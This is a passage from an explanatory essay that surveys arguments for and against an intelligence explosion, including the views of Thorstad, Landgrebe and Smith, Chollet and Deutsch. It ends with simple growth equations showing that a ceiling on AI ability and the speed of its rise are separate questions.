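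Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that AI is far away. We know how stars form from hydrogen, so we can be fairly sure that there is no clever shortcut to making one, but nobody understood AI that well. Yudkowsky added that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years before they arrived and five years before. He said that people are poor at predicting the timing in either direction, so his point applies equally to confident predictions that AI will come soon. Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia now looks much too long. But he never called human-level AI impossible, so later progress is evidence against his dates but not against the rest of his position.

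Aaronson does claim one limit, a ceiling on which computations a machine can perform at all. Above a fairly low threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though perhaps very slowly. He therefore doubts that future machines will be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. He accepts that a mind could run ten thousand times faster than ours, and says we could then understand history only by playing it in extreme slow motion. Such a mind would be superintelligent by most definitions, so the limit he claims doesn't rule out superintelligence.

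Robin Hanson accepts all three of Chalmers's premises but disputes how the improvement would happen. In 2008 he debated this on a shared blog with Yudkowsky, who thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes two of Hanson's later posts. In one he compares a mind to a city, whose parts depend on each other in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole. He thinks both improve best by gradual steps. In the other he says that a theory for improving abilities usually covers only a narrow range of them, so improving many at once is very hard.

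Hanson's comparison with cities gives no reason to expect progress to stop, since cities have grown enormously without anyone discovering a general theory of better cities. The reply in the collection is that an explosion doesn't need one great insight, because a machine that thinks fast and can copy itself might make thousands of small improvements in a short time. Hanson and his opponents therefore disagree about how quickly small improvements can follow one another.

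Two other critics in the collection doubt that one project would leave everyone else behind. The researcher Katja Grace notes that humans took over from species that shared almost no useful information with one another, whereas people share a great deal. If AI developers also learn from each other, progress may speed up across the whole world at once.

Titles are a poor guide to what critics believe. Ramez Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* sounds like a claim about dates, but in its example the gains shrink until the machine levels off at double its original intelligence, which is a ceiling on that process. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* still expects many human-level AIs to produce "progress, but probably not a singularity". It argues that every self-reinforcing process in the Earth's history has eventually met some limit, but accepts that AI could be the first exception.

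The physicist David Deutsch believes in fewer limits than almost anyone else in the debate. The Marginalian (2011) quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he says that progress is unbounded. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for a machine that can think as people do, "must be possible" because a computer can in principle emulate anything that the laws of physics require objects to do. Yet *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes a passage from the same book in which he sees no reason to single out AI as a "mould-breaking technology", since there are already billions of humans.

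Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other. Human brains can therefore think anything an AGI can, if they have enough speed and memory, and technology can supply both. He calls it a fallacy to worry that AGIs will surpass humans by running on ever better hardware, because the same hardware will speed up human thought, much as writing did.

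Deutsch does set one limit, that no mind can have thoughts permanently beyond human reach. But he also needs people to be upgraded about as fast as machines, and universal computation doesn't guarantee that. Chalmers expects a biological brain to limit any enhancement built around it. The collection's reply to a similar argument is that engineers can't install an AI's algorithm in their own neurons. If human upgrades lag by even a few decades, machines could be far more capable than people for all that time, although people could in principle catch up.

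Deutsch also offers a historical reason to doubt that thinkers always improve things quickly. He says our ancestors had brains capable of innovation for hundreds of thousands of years, but almost nothing changed in that time because their cultures suppressed new ideas. In Chalmers's terms, they had the capacity, but a defeater stopped them from using it. This account of prehistory is speculative. Even if it is right, cultural suppression may not hold back AI research today, since AI companies reward people for new ideas and Deutsch himself thinks the Enlightenment changed this.

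He has also been sceptical about timing. *Knowledge Creation and AI*, a summary of one of his talks by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists his points that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign that it is imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. His test for AGI is whether a program can create explanations and choose its own aims, so a program that only gets better at a fixed task, such as chess, doesn't bring AGI closer. Systems that discover new mathematics are harder to dismiss in this way.

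### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad points out that rapid growth often fades. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, long before the Earth ran out of room.

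His first reason for doubt is that a prediction as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, and showing that one is physically possible isn't enough. Arguments from the brain and from evolution therefore give him little reason to change his mind, because they concern what machines could do, while he is asking how fast they will improve.

His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. From 1971 to 2014, companies kept Moore's law going by spending vastly more on research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad grants that AI researchers would handle large amounts of knowledge better than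 humans, but says that the easy discoveries will already have been made, whoever is doing the research.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If AI instantly did nine months' worth of the work on a ten-month project, the rest would still take a month, so the project would go only ten times faster. His examples of slow steps include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, also expect slow steps outside the laboratory to hold AI back.

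Computing power could be another bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes sceptics who think researchers must eventually test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing power. If they are right, a laboratory with a million AI researchers and no extra chips would make much less than a million times the progress. Progress could still be fast by ordinary standards. If research went ten times faster, a decade of it would take a year. This kind of bottleneck slows research without limiting what it can eventually achieve.

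Fourth, Thorstad points to physical constraints, and here he comes closest to claiming a limit on technology. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. These are limits on present methods. Thorstad allows that people may find ways round some of them, and concludes only that growth will slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards.

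Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Researchers who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

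This last argument depends heavily on the measure. A chess player who gains 400 rating points has ten times the expected ratio of points won to points lost against the same opponent, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Chalmers had already warned that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another that only rescales the first. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure, but they would then have to show that machines with high scores on it would have the powers they predict.

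Thorstad also examines two arguments on the other side. In one, Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns a talent for design, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer.

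In the other argument, Nick Bostrom says that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Growth can run away in his model only if improvement gets easier as machines become more intelligent. To support the claim that it does, Bostrom supposes that computers have doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. The history of Moore's law shows that the effort was far from constant. Thorstad has therefore removed Bostrom's evidence that improvement gets easier, and the record of hardware suggests that it gets harder.

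### Who has to prove what

Chalmers says that opponents should name the obstacle they expect to stop the explosion, and that proponents should argue that nothing will stop it. Thorstad places the burden of proof on proponents, but he also does what Chalmers asks of opponents by naming diminishing returns, bottlenecks and shortages as obstacles.

The more confident a critic is, the more specific the critic must be. Someone who gives each of the five claims at least 80 per cent can't give the forecast less than about 33 per cent. To get down to 1 per cent, a critic must give at least one claim less than 40 per cent, because five claims at 40 per cent come to slightly more than 1 per cent. A very confident critic should therefore tell Chalmers where the forecast is weakest, and "the date" is an acceptable answer. The believer's burden is heavier, because anyone who gives the whole forecast 90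 per cent must average about 98 per cent on the five claims.

The lack of an intelligence explosion so far is weak evidence about the future, though some critics think it settles the matter. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the explosion "an elegant theoretical possibility" that nobody has observed in sixty years of trying. It adds that no AI system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people, because people still define what the system searches for and how it measures success. This is good evidence against anyone who says the explosion has already happened. But Good's argument begins with a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and until one exists, believers and sceptics both expect no explosion. The lack of one counts a little more against Chalmers's suggestion that the process could, in principle, start from a machine well below the human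 level.

### Fast and slow versions

Some readers object that Thorstad treats two different forecasts as one: that machines will become superintelligent within months or a few years, and that growth will accelerate but take much longer. These readers point out that standard models of economic growth include strong diminishing returns to research but still predict faster-than-exponential growth if AI can do most useful work and people can turn its earnings into more AI workers. On this view, Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle whether growth will accelerate.

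The reply is that Thorstad never treated diminishing returns as decisive. They are one of his five reasons for demanding a strong argument for an intelligence explosion, and he finds the leading arguments too weak. He is also writing about the intelligence of machines, not the size of the economy. In a footnote, he distinguishes the claim he disputes from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

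That is a fair account of his paper, but it leaves the slow version largely unexamined. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, supporters of the singularity hypothesis usually expect machines to leave human intelligence far behind within a few years, or even months. Someone who expects the same rise to take forty years is making a different forecast. Some of Thorstad's reasons still apply to that forecast, since ideas will keep getting harder to find throughout the process. Others are much weaker against it, because forty years is enough time to build many factories.

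Ord also points out that growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the time each generation takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation had to wait a year for new chips, growth could not reach infinity this way, but it could still outpace every exponential if the factor of improvement rose with each generation.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* assesses the recent criticism by academic philosophers and accepts part of it. Its author finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but thinks it credible that recursive self-improvement could soon change the abilities of foundation models enough to matter for safety. (Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers adapt to many tasks.) Thorstad commends attempts to argue that AI is dangerous without assuming a singularity. He thinks those arguments have more to prove,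 because slower growth would give people more time to learn about the machines and respond to them.

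## The view that there really are limits

Some critics do claim that something is impossible, but they disagree about what. Different critics say that machines cannot really think, that computers cannot reach human intelligence, that no intelligence is general, or that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. Some of these claims could be true even if an intelligence explosion is possible.

### Thought, computation and Gödel's theorem

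In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following the right program isn't enough to make a computer understand the symbols it handles, however good its answers are. This doesn't rule out thinking machines, since Searle called our own bodies and brains machines, as Rapaport (2024) notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* His conclusion matters little to a forecast of an intelligence explosion, because a program that designed better programs could start the process even if it understood nothing.

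The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no computer can match everything a human mind can do. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which applies to any set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that covers basic arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such set, a statement that amounts to "these rules do not prove this statement". If the rules proved it, they would lead to a contradiction. So they don't prove it, which makes it true. Lucas held that every computer works by such a set of rules, and concluded that for each computer there is a truth that it cannot prove but a person can see.

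The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate.

The usual objection is that the person has no advantage over the computer. We can see that Gödel's statement is true only by assuming that the rules are consistent, and the computer can also prove that if its rules are consistent, the statement is true. To do better, a person would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could check that for rules as complicated as those of a human mind. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky says the standard answer to people who use Gödel against human-level AI is to ask why their argument doesn't rule out humans.

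Penrose thinks human brains contain something that computers lack. But as Chalmers points out, an artificial system need not be a classical computer, and engineers might one day build one that uses the same physics as brains. Even an ordinary computer that could never match a mathematician's insight into Gödel's statements might surpass people at most other intellectual work, including the design of computers.

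In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of early AI researchers, who mostly tried to write down knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. He argued that skilled people rely on their bodies and on a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can fully state as rules. He was right that such skill is very hard to write down. But neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules for recognising a face. His objection is therefore strongest as a claim about the limits of rule-based AI.

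### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most detailed recent case for a limit. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The core argument remains the same in the second edition (2025):

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
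2. A computer can reproduce what a system does only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
3. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

"Complex" is a technical term here, and Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, describes the seven features that define it. For example, the parts of a complex system and their functions can change. The system draws on a steady supply of energy, so it doesn't settle into equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and tiny differences at the start can become large ones later. The weather and the stock market are both complex systems.

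The feature that matters most for machine learning is non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over all possible gamblers, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a gambler who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90. In the long run almost every individual loses about 5 per cent a round, so the average over many gamblers is a very poor guide to how any one of them will do.

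Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic because people keep creating situations, in conversation, politics or childcare, that no earlier sample contained. A machine-learning system is trained to make few errors on a sample of data, which guarantees good performance later only if the later data come from the same source with the same statistics. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of human behaviour could ever be adequate, so low error in training does not guarantee good performance afterwards.

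That is a good reason to think machines aren't guaranteed to succeed, but they still could. Human brains also learn from the past and act in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and call themselves strict materialists, so they agree that at least one kind of physical system can succeed. Their case therefore depends on the claim that engineers cannot build another such system.

One reply relies on Deutsch's claim that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, including the brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the brain's surroundings. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment.

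The point about measurement is a strong objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith say they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. They therefore use "impossible" to mean that people can never get this information. In their last point, they ask too much of the simulation, because a simulated person who coped as well as a real one would be human-level AI, even if neither could predict the future.

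Simon's reply is the best one because it works even if nobody can ever copy a brain. He distinguishes a model of a particular hurricane from a model of hurricanes in general. Perhaps no model will ever predict exactly when and where a given storm reaches land, but meteorologists can still build models that behave as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, an artificial mind would only have to be intelligent, without duplicating any actual person. Simon sees no clear reason why it must be as complex as a human to be intelligent.

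He also doubts that people master complex systems in the way the argument requires. We cope with hurricanes partly by using imperfect computer models. If that counts as coping, imperfect models are good enough for machines too. If it doesn't, humans can't cope with hurricanes either, and AI wouldn't need to in order to reach human level.

Rapaport likewise asks why human-level AI would need a perfect model when humans get by without one. Landgrebe and Smith deny requiring perfection. They say nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even how a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met. But as Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) observes, we build things we don't understand all the time. The reviewer suggests that the argument may show that AI will never come with formal guarantees of safety, rather than that nobody can build it.

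The book's arguments also fall short of proving impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, because assuming that one can leads to a contradiction. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith give no such proof. They show at most that known mathematics is inadequate, and they sometimes write "existing" mathematics themselves. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. The book says that leading scientists have ruled out such a revolution, citing Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whose opinions deserve weight but are not a proof.

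### What recent AI shows about the argument

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that human-level AI is impossible because it would need to emulate how people behave in dialogue, and there can be no mathematical models of that behaviour. Since then, chatbots have learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a chatbot only computes likely continuations of a text and knows nothing about the world. That objection is mostly about understanding, and does less to show that machines can't do what people do with language.

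Landgrebe and Smith now spend much of their time on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They point out that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one programming test in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which makes models look better than they are. Some of the flaws made models look worse, because the tests rejected programs that worked.

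Leading models at first solved about 23 per cent of the problems on a newer test, built partly from private code to prevent memorisation, compared with over 70 per cent on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder. They say that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis, and that a model may still have an ability even if a test overstated it.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of symbols that are absent from their training material. New mathematics is a better test of this than benchmarks, because a machine can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist yet. The 2026 proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations is very hard to reconcile with their prediction, because it shows that machines can produce something new and correct that human experts had long failed to find.

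The result doesn't refute the whole argument. Mathematics has fixed rules, and a computer can check a finished proof, so a machine can try an enormous number of ideas and discard the bad ones. There is no such check for looking after a group of small children. The result does concern the equations of fluid flow, and turbulence is one of Landgrebe and Smith's favourite examples of a complex system, but proving a theorem about the equations is not the same as predicting the course of a real river. Someone could still hold that machines will fail in open-ended, changing situations, but they would have to explain why machines that solve new problems in mathematics, which was supposed to require great insight, must always fail elsewhere.

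Their 2026 paper also draws on practical intelligence, the largely unconscious know-how that guides much of what people do. They say machines can never acquire it because nobody could supply the training data. This is close to Dreyfus's view. The argument would be more convincing if machines could learn only from records of human behaviour, but a robot can also learn by acting and observing the results.

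### Chollet's essay

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay against the intelligence explosion in 2017. It cites a 2015 survey in which 29 per cent of AI researchers called an explosion likely or highly likely, and another 21 per cent considered it a serious possibility. Yudkowsky's reply gives the essay's title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but a repost by the Lifeboat Foundation is titled "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", so Chollet appears to have softened the title after publication.

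The essay contains claims about both limits and speed. Chollet writes that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI over a very long time, but he denies that this AI could then develop an AI greater than itself.

His first claim about limits is that no intelligence is general. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He says that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

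Yudkowsky objects that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns, where nothing anyone learns is of any use. Our world has patterns, and some methods can learn many more of them than others. Suppose you want to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. One method is always to give heads a 73 per cent chance, which works very well for exactly one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss this chance of landing heads:

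(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, but it cannot detect that heads and tails are alternating. A person would notice this within a dozen tosses, and so is more general than the rule. The theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than a person.

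Chollet next claims that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up outside human society don't develop normal human abilities. He concludes that improving an agent's brain alone can't make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone can't raise a factory's output.

Yudkowsky agrees that every learner needs some experience, but says this doesn't show that it needs a lot. The program AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go than any person by playing against itself for three days, without studying any human games. Go is a favourable case because a computer can generate as many games as it needs, whereas a medical researcher has to wait for patients to respond to a drug. But that wait limits the speed of learning, so this part of Chollet's claim about limits becomes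 a claim about speed.

Chollet also argues that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the great unsolved problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences among people reveal little about what a different design could do. Someone who studied only chimpanzees could have used the same reasoning to conclude that no primate would ever walk on the Moon.

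The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog *Windows on Theory*, agrees with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. He adds that this doesn't settle what machines could do, because a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large enough and ran fast enough.

Chollet argues that no AI will design a better one, because billions of people have lived and none has designed an intelligence alone. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objects that the same argument would work against any unsolved problem, since everyone fails at a problem until someone first solves it.

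### Chollet on speed

The rest of the essay concerns speed. Chollet says recursive self-improvement is already common. Better manufacturing robots make still better ones, and science produces tools that help scientists. He says these processes don't explode because when one part improves, another becomes a bottleneck, so he thinks their progress is roughly linear. In his view, physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He also says that computers have become only incrementally more useful since 1992, although the numbers of programmers and transistors have grown exponentially.

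Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially even though it depends on many inputs that could have held it back. This refutes Chollet's broadest claim, that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor. But steady economic growth of a few per cent a year is not an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has recently progressed at a steady pace and blames human institutions, which he would not expect to slow a single unified AI.

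Unlike Chollet, Barak thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because researchers use what they discover to make more discoveries. Quantum physics helped engineers build computers, for example, and computer simulations now help physicists. Part of the dispute is about measurement, since there is no agreed unit for scientific progress. The number of papers has grown rapidly, but discoveries as important as relativity may not have become more frequent.

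The bottleneck argument holds up better against these replies than the claim of linear progress does. The forum commenter considers it the only valid argument in the essay and traces it to Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky himself allows for large bottlenecks. He suggests that progress might be only fifty times faster if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers.

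Chollet has since restated the argument without the word "impossible". In a podcast clip titled *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real, but that it "typically" doesn't lead to an explosion. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he looks for a definition of intelligence that lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and with humans, so he doesn't think such comparisons are meaningless.

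More recently, Chollet has proposed an upper limit on intelligence. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". By this he means how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. He compares raising this efficiency to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a ball that is already nearly round can't improve much. According to Towell, Chollet thinks humans are already close to the bound and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools.

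Towell accepts that such a bound exists but doubts that the tools make up the difference. A scientist can write 500 variables in a notebook but still think about only a handful together. AlphaFold can take account of thousands of interactions within a protein at once. Even if Chollet is right about the bound, it doesn't rule out superintelligence as most people define it. A machine that learned exactly as efficiently as a person could still think much faster, remember everything and work with a million copies of itself.

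### No single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly objects to the idea of being "smarter than humans". In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which a machine could surpass us. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it superhuman. Kelly expects many kinds of machine intelligence, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

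Kelly is right that a single number for intelligence would hide a great deal, but comparisons often don't need one. If a machine were better than every person at physics, programming, persuasion and planning, it would make no practical difference that nobody could combine those abilities into one score. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Chollet's octopus. Even if it makes no sense to say that humans are absolutely more intelligent than octopuses, only humans have nuclear weapons. Still, Kelly's view supports Chalmers's point that an explosion in programming ability might leave other abilities behind.

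Ben Garfinkel and colleagues parodied this and several other objections in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017). They pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They argue that size has many dimensions, so "larger than a human" is meaningless, and that a human together with a machine will always be larger than the machine alone. They also appeal to Gödel's theorem. Cranes and ships are larger than humans, so each argument must contain a mistake, and a reader who finds it can look for the same mistake in arguments about intelligence.

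The parody doesn't show that superintelligence is possible. We know that large machines exist because we have seen them, and we have agreed ways to measure length and weight. It also doesn't answer an argument that names a specific obstacle, such as a shortage of experimental data. It works best against people who draw conclusions about what engineers can build from the vagueness of a word.

### Which limits would exclude an explosion

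Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion would rule out a rise to superintelligence, but not every kind of runaway improvement. They accept that narrow AI can beat people at particular tasks, such as Go, and AI research might be another. Machines could then rapidly get better at designing other narrow machines without ever becoming generally intelligent.

| If this claim is true | Could there still be an explosion that leads to superintelligence? |
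|---|---|
| Machines don't really understand anything (Searle, about programs) | Yes, because the forecast concerns what machines can do |
| Computers lack some human mathematical insight (Lucas and Penrose) | Yes, with other kinds of machine, or with computers that surpass people at most other work |
| Nobody can write human know-how down as rules (Dreyfus) | Yes, with machines that learn |
| Nobody can build human-level AI (Landgrebe and Smith) | No |
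| No intelligence is completely general (Chollet) | Yes, because machines could still be more general than people |
| Intelligence depends on its situation (Chollet) | Yes, unless the experience that machines need takes too long to acquire |
| No AI can develop an AI greater than itself (Chollet) | No, although civilisation could still improve AI gradually |
| Bottlenecks keep progress roughly linear (Chollet) | No, although machines could still become superintelligent slowly |
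| Learning efficiency has an upper bound (Chollet's recent view) | Yes, through speed, memory and numbers |
| Intelligence has no single scale (Kelly) | Yes, if machines improve rapidly in most of the abilities that matter |

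## Whether a ceiling and a speed depend on each other

How high something can go and how fast it rises are separate matters. A kettle cannot heat water much past 100°C, but it gets there in a few minutes. Savings at 1 per cent interest can grow for ever, but they take about 70 years to double. Yet people on both sides of this debate infer one from the other. Some say that anyone who expects no intelligence explosion must believe in a ceiling, while others start from a ceiling and conclude that there will be no explosion. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that everything that looks like exponential growth eventually runs into limits. It predicts that AI will meet limits of computing power, algorithms and data "quite soon", and concludes that AI is less of a risk than it seems. That conclusion depends on the limits being close, because distant ones would leave plenty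 of room for an explosion first.

### A simple growth equation

Let *A* stand for the ability of AI systems, including their ability to do AI research. The more able they are, the faster they can make AI better. As Ord explains, economists often describe this kind of feedback with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

The left side is the rate at which ability rises. The constant *k* scales this rate, and the exponent *r* sets how strongly it depends on current ability. Doubling the ability doubles the rate if *r* is 1, quadruples it if *r* is 2, and raises it by about 41 per cent if *r* is 1/2.

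Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year. Ability at first grows at 10 per cent a year whatever *r* is, but its later growth depends heavily on *r*.

| *r* | How ability grows | Time to reach 500 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | More and more slowly, but without end | About 1.25 million years |
| 0 | In a straight line | 4,990 years |
| 1/2 | Faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential | 427 years |
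| 1 | Exponentially | 62 years |
| 2 | Faster than any exponential, reaching infinity after ten years | 9.98 years |

None of these curves has a ceiling, because even in the top row ability eventually passes every finite level. For *r* = 1/2 the solution is *A* = (1 + 0.05*t*)², so ability reaches 500 when 1 + 0.05*t* = √500 ≈ 22.36, after about 427 years. For *r* = 2 the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), so ability grows without bound as *t* approaches ten years, when the denominator reaches zero.

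The percentage growth rate explains the difference. With *r* = 1/2, it falls from 10 per cent a year at the start to 1 per cent a year when ability reaches 100. With *r* = 1 it stays at 10 per cent, and with *r* = 2 it rises to 1,000 per cent a year by the same point. If superintelligence begins at an ability of 500, a critic who thinks *r* is 1/2 expects it to arrive centuries from now, without an explosion.

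Whether the exponent is above or below 1 doesn't determine how fast ability grows, though. With *r* = 1.1 and the same *k*, ability takes 46 years to reach 500 and goes to infinity after a hundred years. With *r* = 1/2 and *k* = 10, it reaches 500 in a little over four years, although its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

More detailed models also allow slow growth without a ceiling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. The share that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. Technology has no ceiling in this model, but it explodes only if the returns to research are above a threshold, as they were in 49 per cent of the simulations. Below the threshold, it grows more slowly than an exponential. So an explosion can happen even if some tasks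 always require humans, provided that their share shrinks fast enough.

### Adding a ceiling

To put a ceiling of 1,000 on the explosive case, multiply the growth rate by a factor that shrinks to zero as ability approaches 1,000:

d*A*/d*t* = 0.1*A*²(1 − *A*/1000)

While ability is small, the factor in brackets is almost exactly 1, so it hardly affects growth. It halves the rate when ability is 500 and would stop growth at 1,000. In this model, ability reaches 10 after about nine years and 500 after 10.05 years. It goes from 100 to 900 in about seven weeks and then flattens out. People living through those weeks would surely call them an explosion, even though ability never reaches 1,000.

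The same factor also works with *r* = 1/2, which completes the four combinations. The table shows how long ability takes to rise 500-fold.

| | Slow growth (*r* = 1/2) | Explosive growth (*r* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 427 years | 9.98 years |
| Ceiling at 1,000 | 537 years | 10.05 years |

The ceiling adds about 25 days to the explosive rise. Changing *r* from 2 to 1/2 adds more than four hundred years, with or without a ceiling. So a critic can expect slow growth without believing in a ceiling, and someone who believes in a ceiling can still expect an explosion.

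A ceiling can prevent an explosion, but only if it is very low. If no machine could ever be more than 1.5 times as able as the first one, no value of *r* would lead to superintelligence. But suppose superintelligence begins at 100 and the ceiling is at 120. With *r* = 2, ability still reaches 100 after 10.4 years, compared with 9.9 years without a ceiling. A critic who argues from a ceiling therefore needs some evidence of where it is.

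Software on fixed hardware must have a ceiling. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so at least one of them must be at least as good as all the others. Some people who forecast an explosion driven by better software accept this, but say the ceiling is probably far above the first AI systems that could do all the research themselves.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers whether intelligence as a whole might have a maximum. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scores it from zero to one. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but machines could get ever closer to it. At face value, he says, the maximum makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He then asks where humans are on the scale.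 If they are near the top, even machines with enormous computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. If they are near the bottom, people might experience the rise in machine intelligence as an explosion even though it has a limit.

Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of his intelligence scale but says he can't rule it out. He points out that small differences near the maximum may matter a lot, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. His scale doesn't settle either question, because it doesn't place humans or show how much practical power a small rise in score would bring.

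### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Many critics expect no explosion because they think returns will diminish. Some diminishing gains add up to a finite total, but others do not.

Chalmers gives the example of gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. These gains imply a ceiling, because the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first one.

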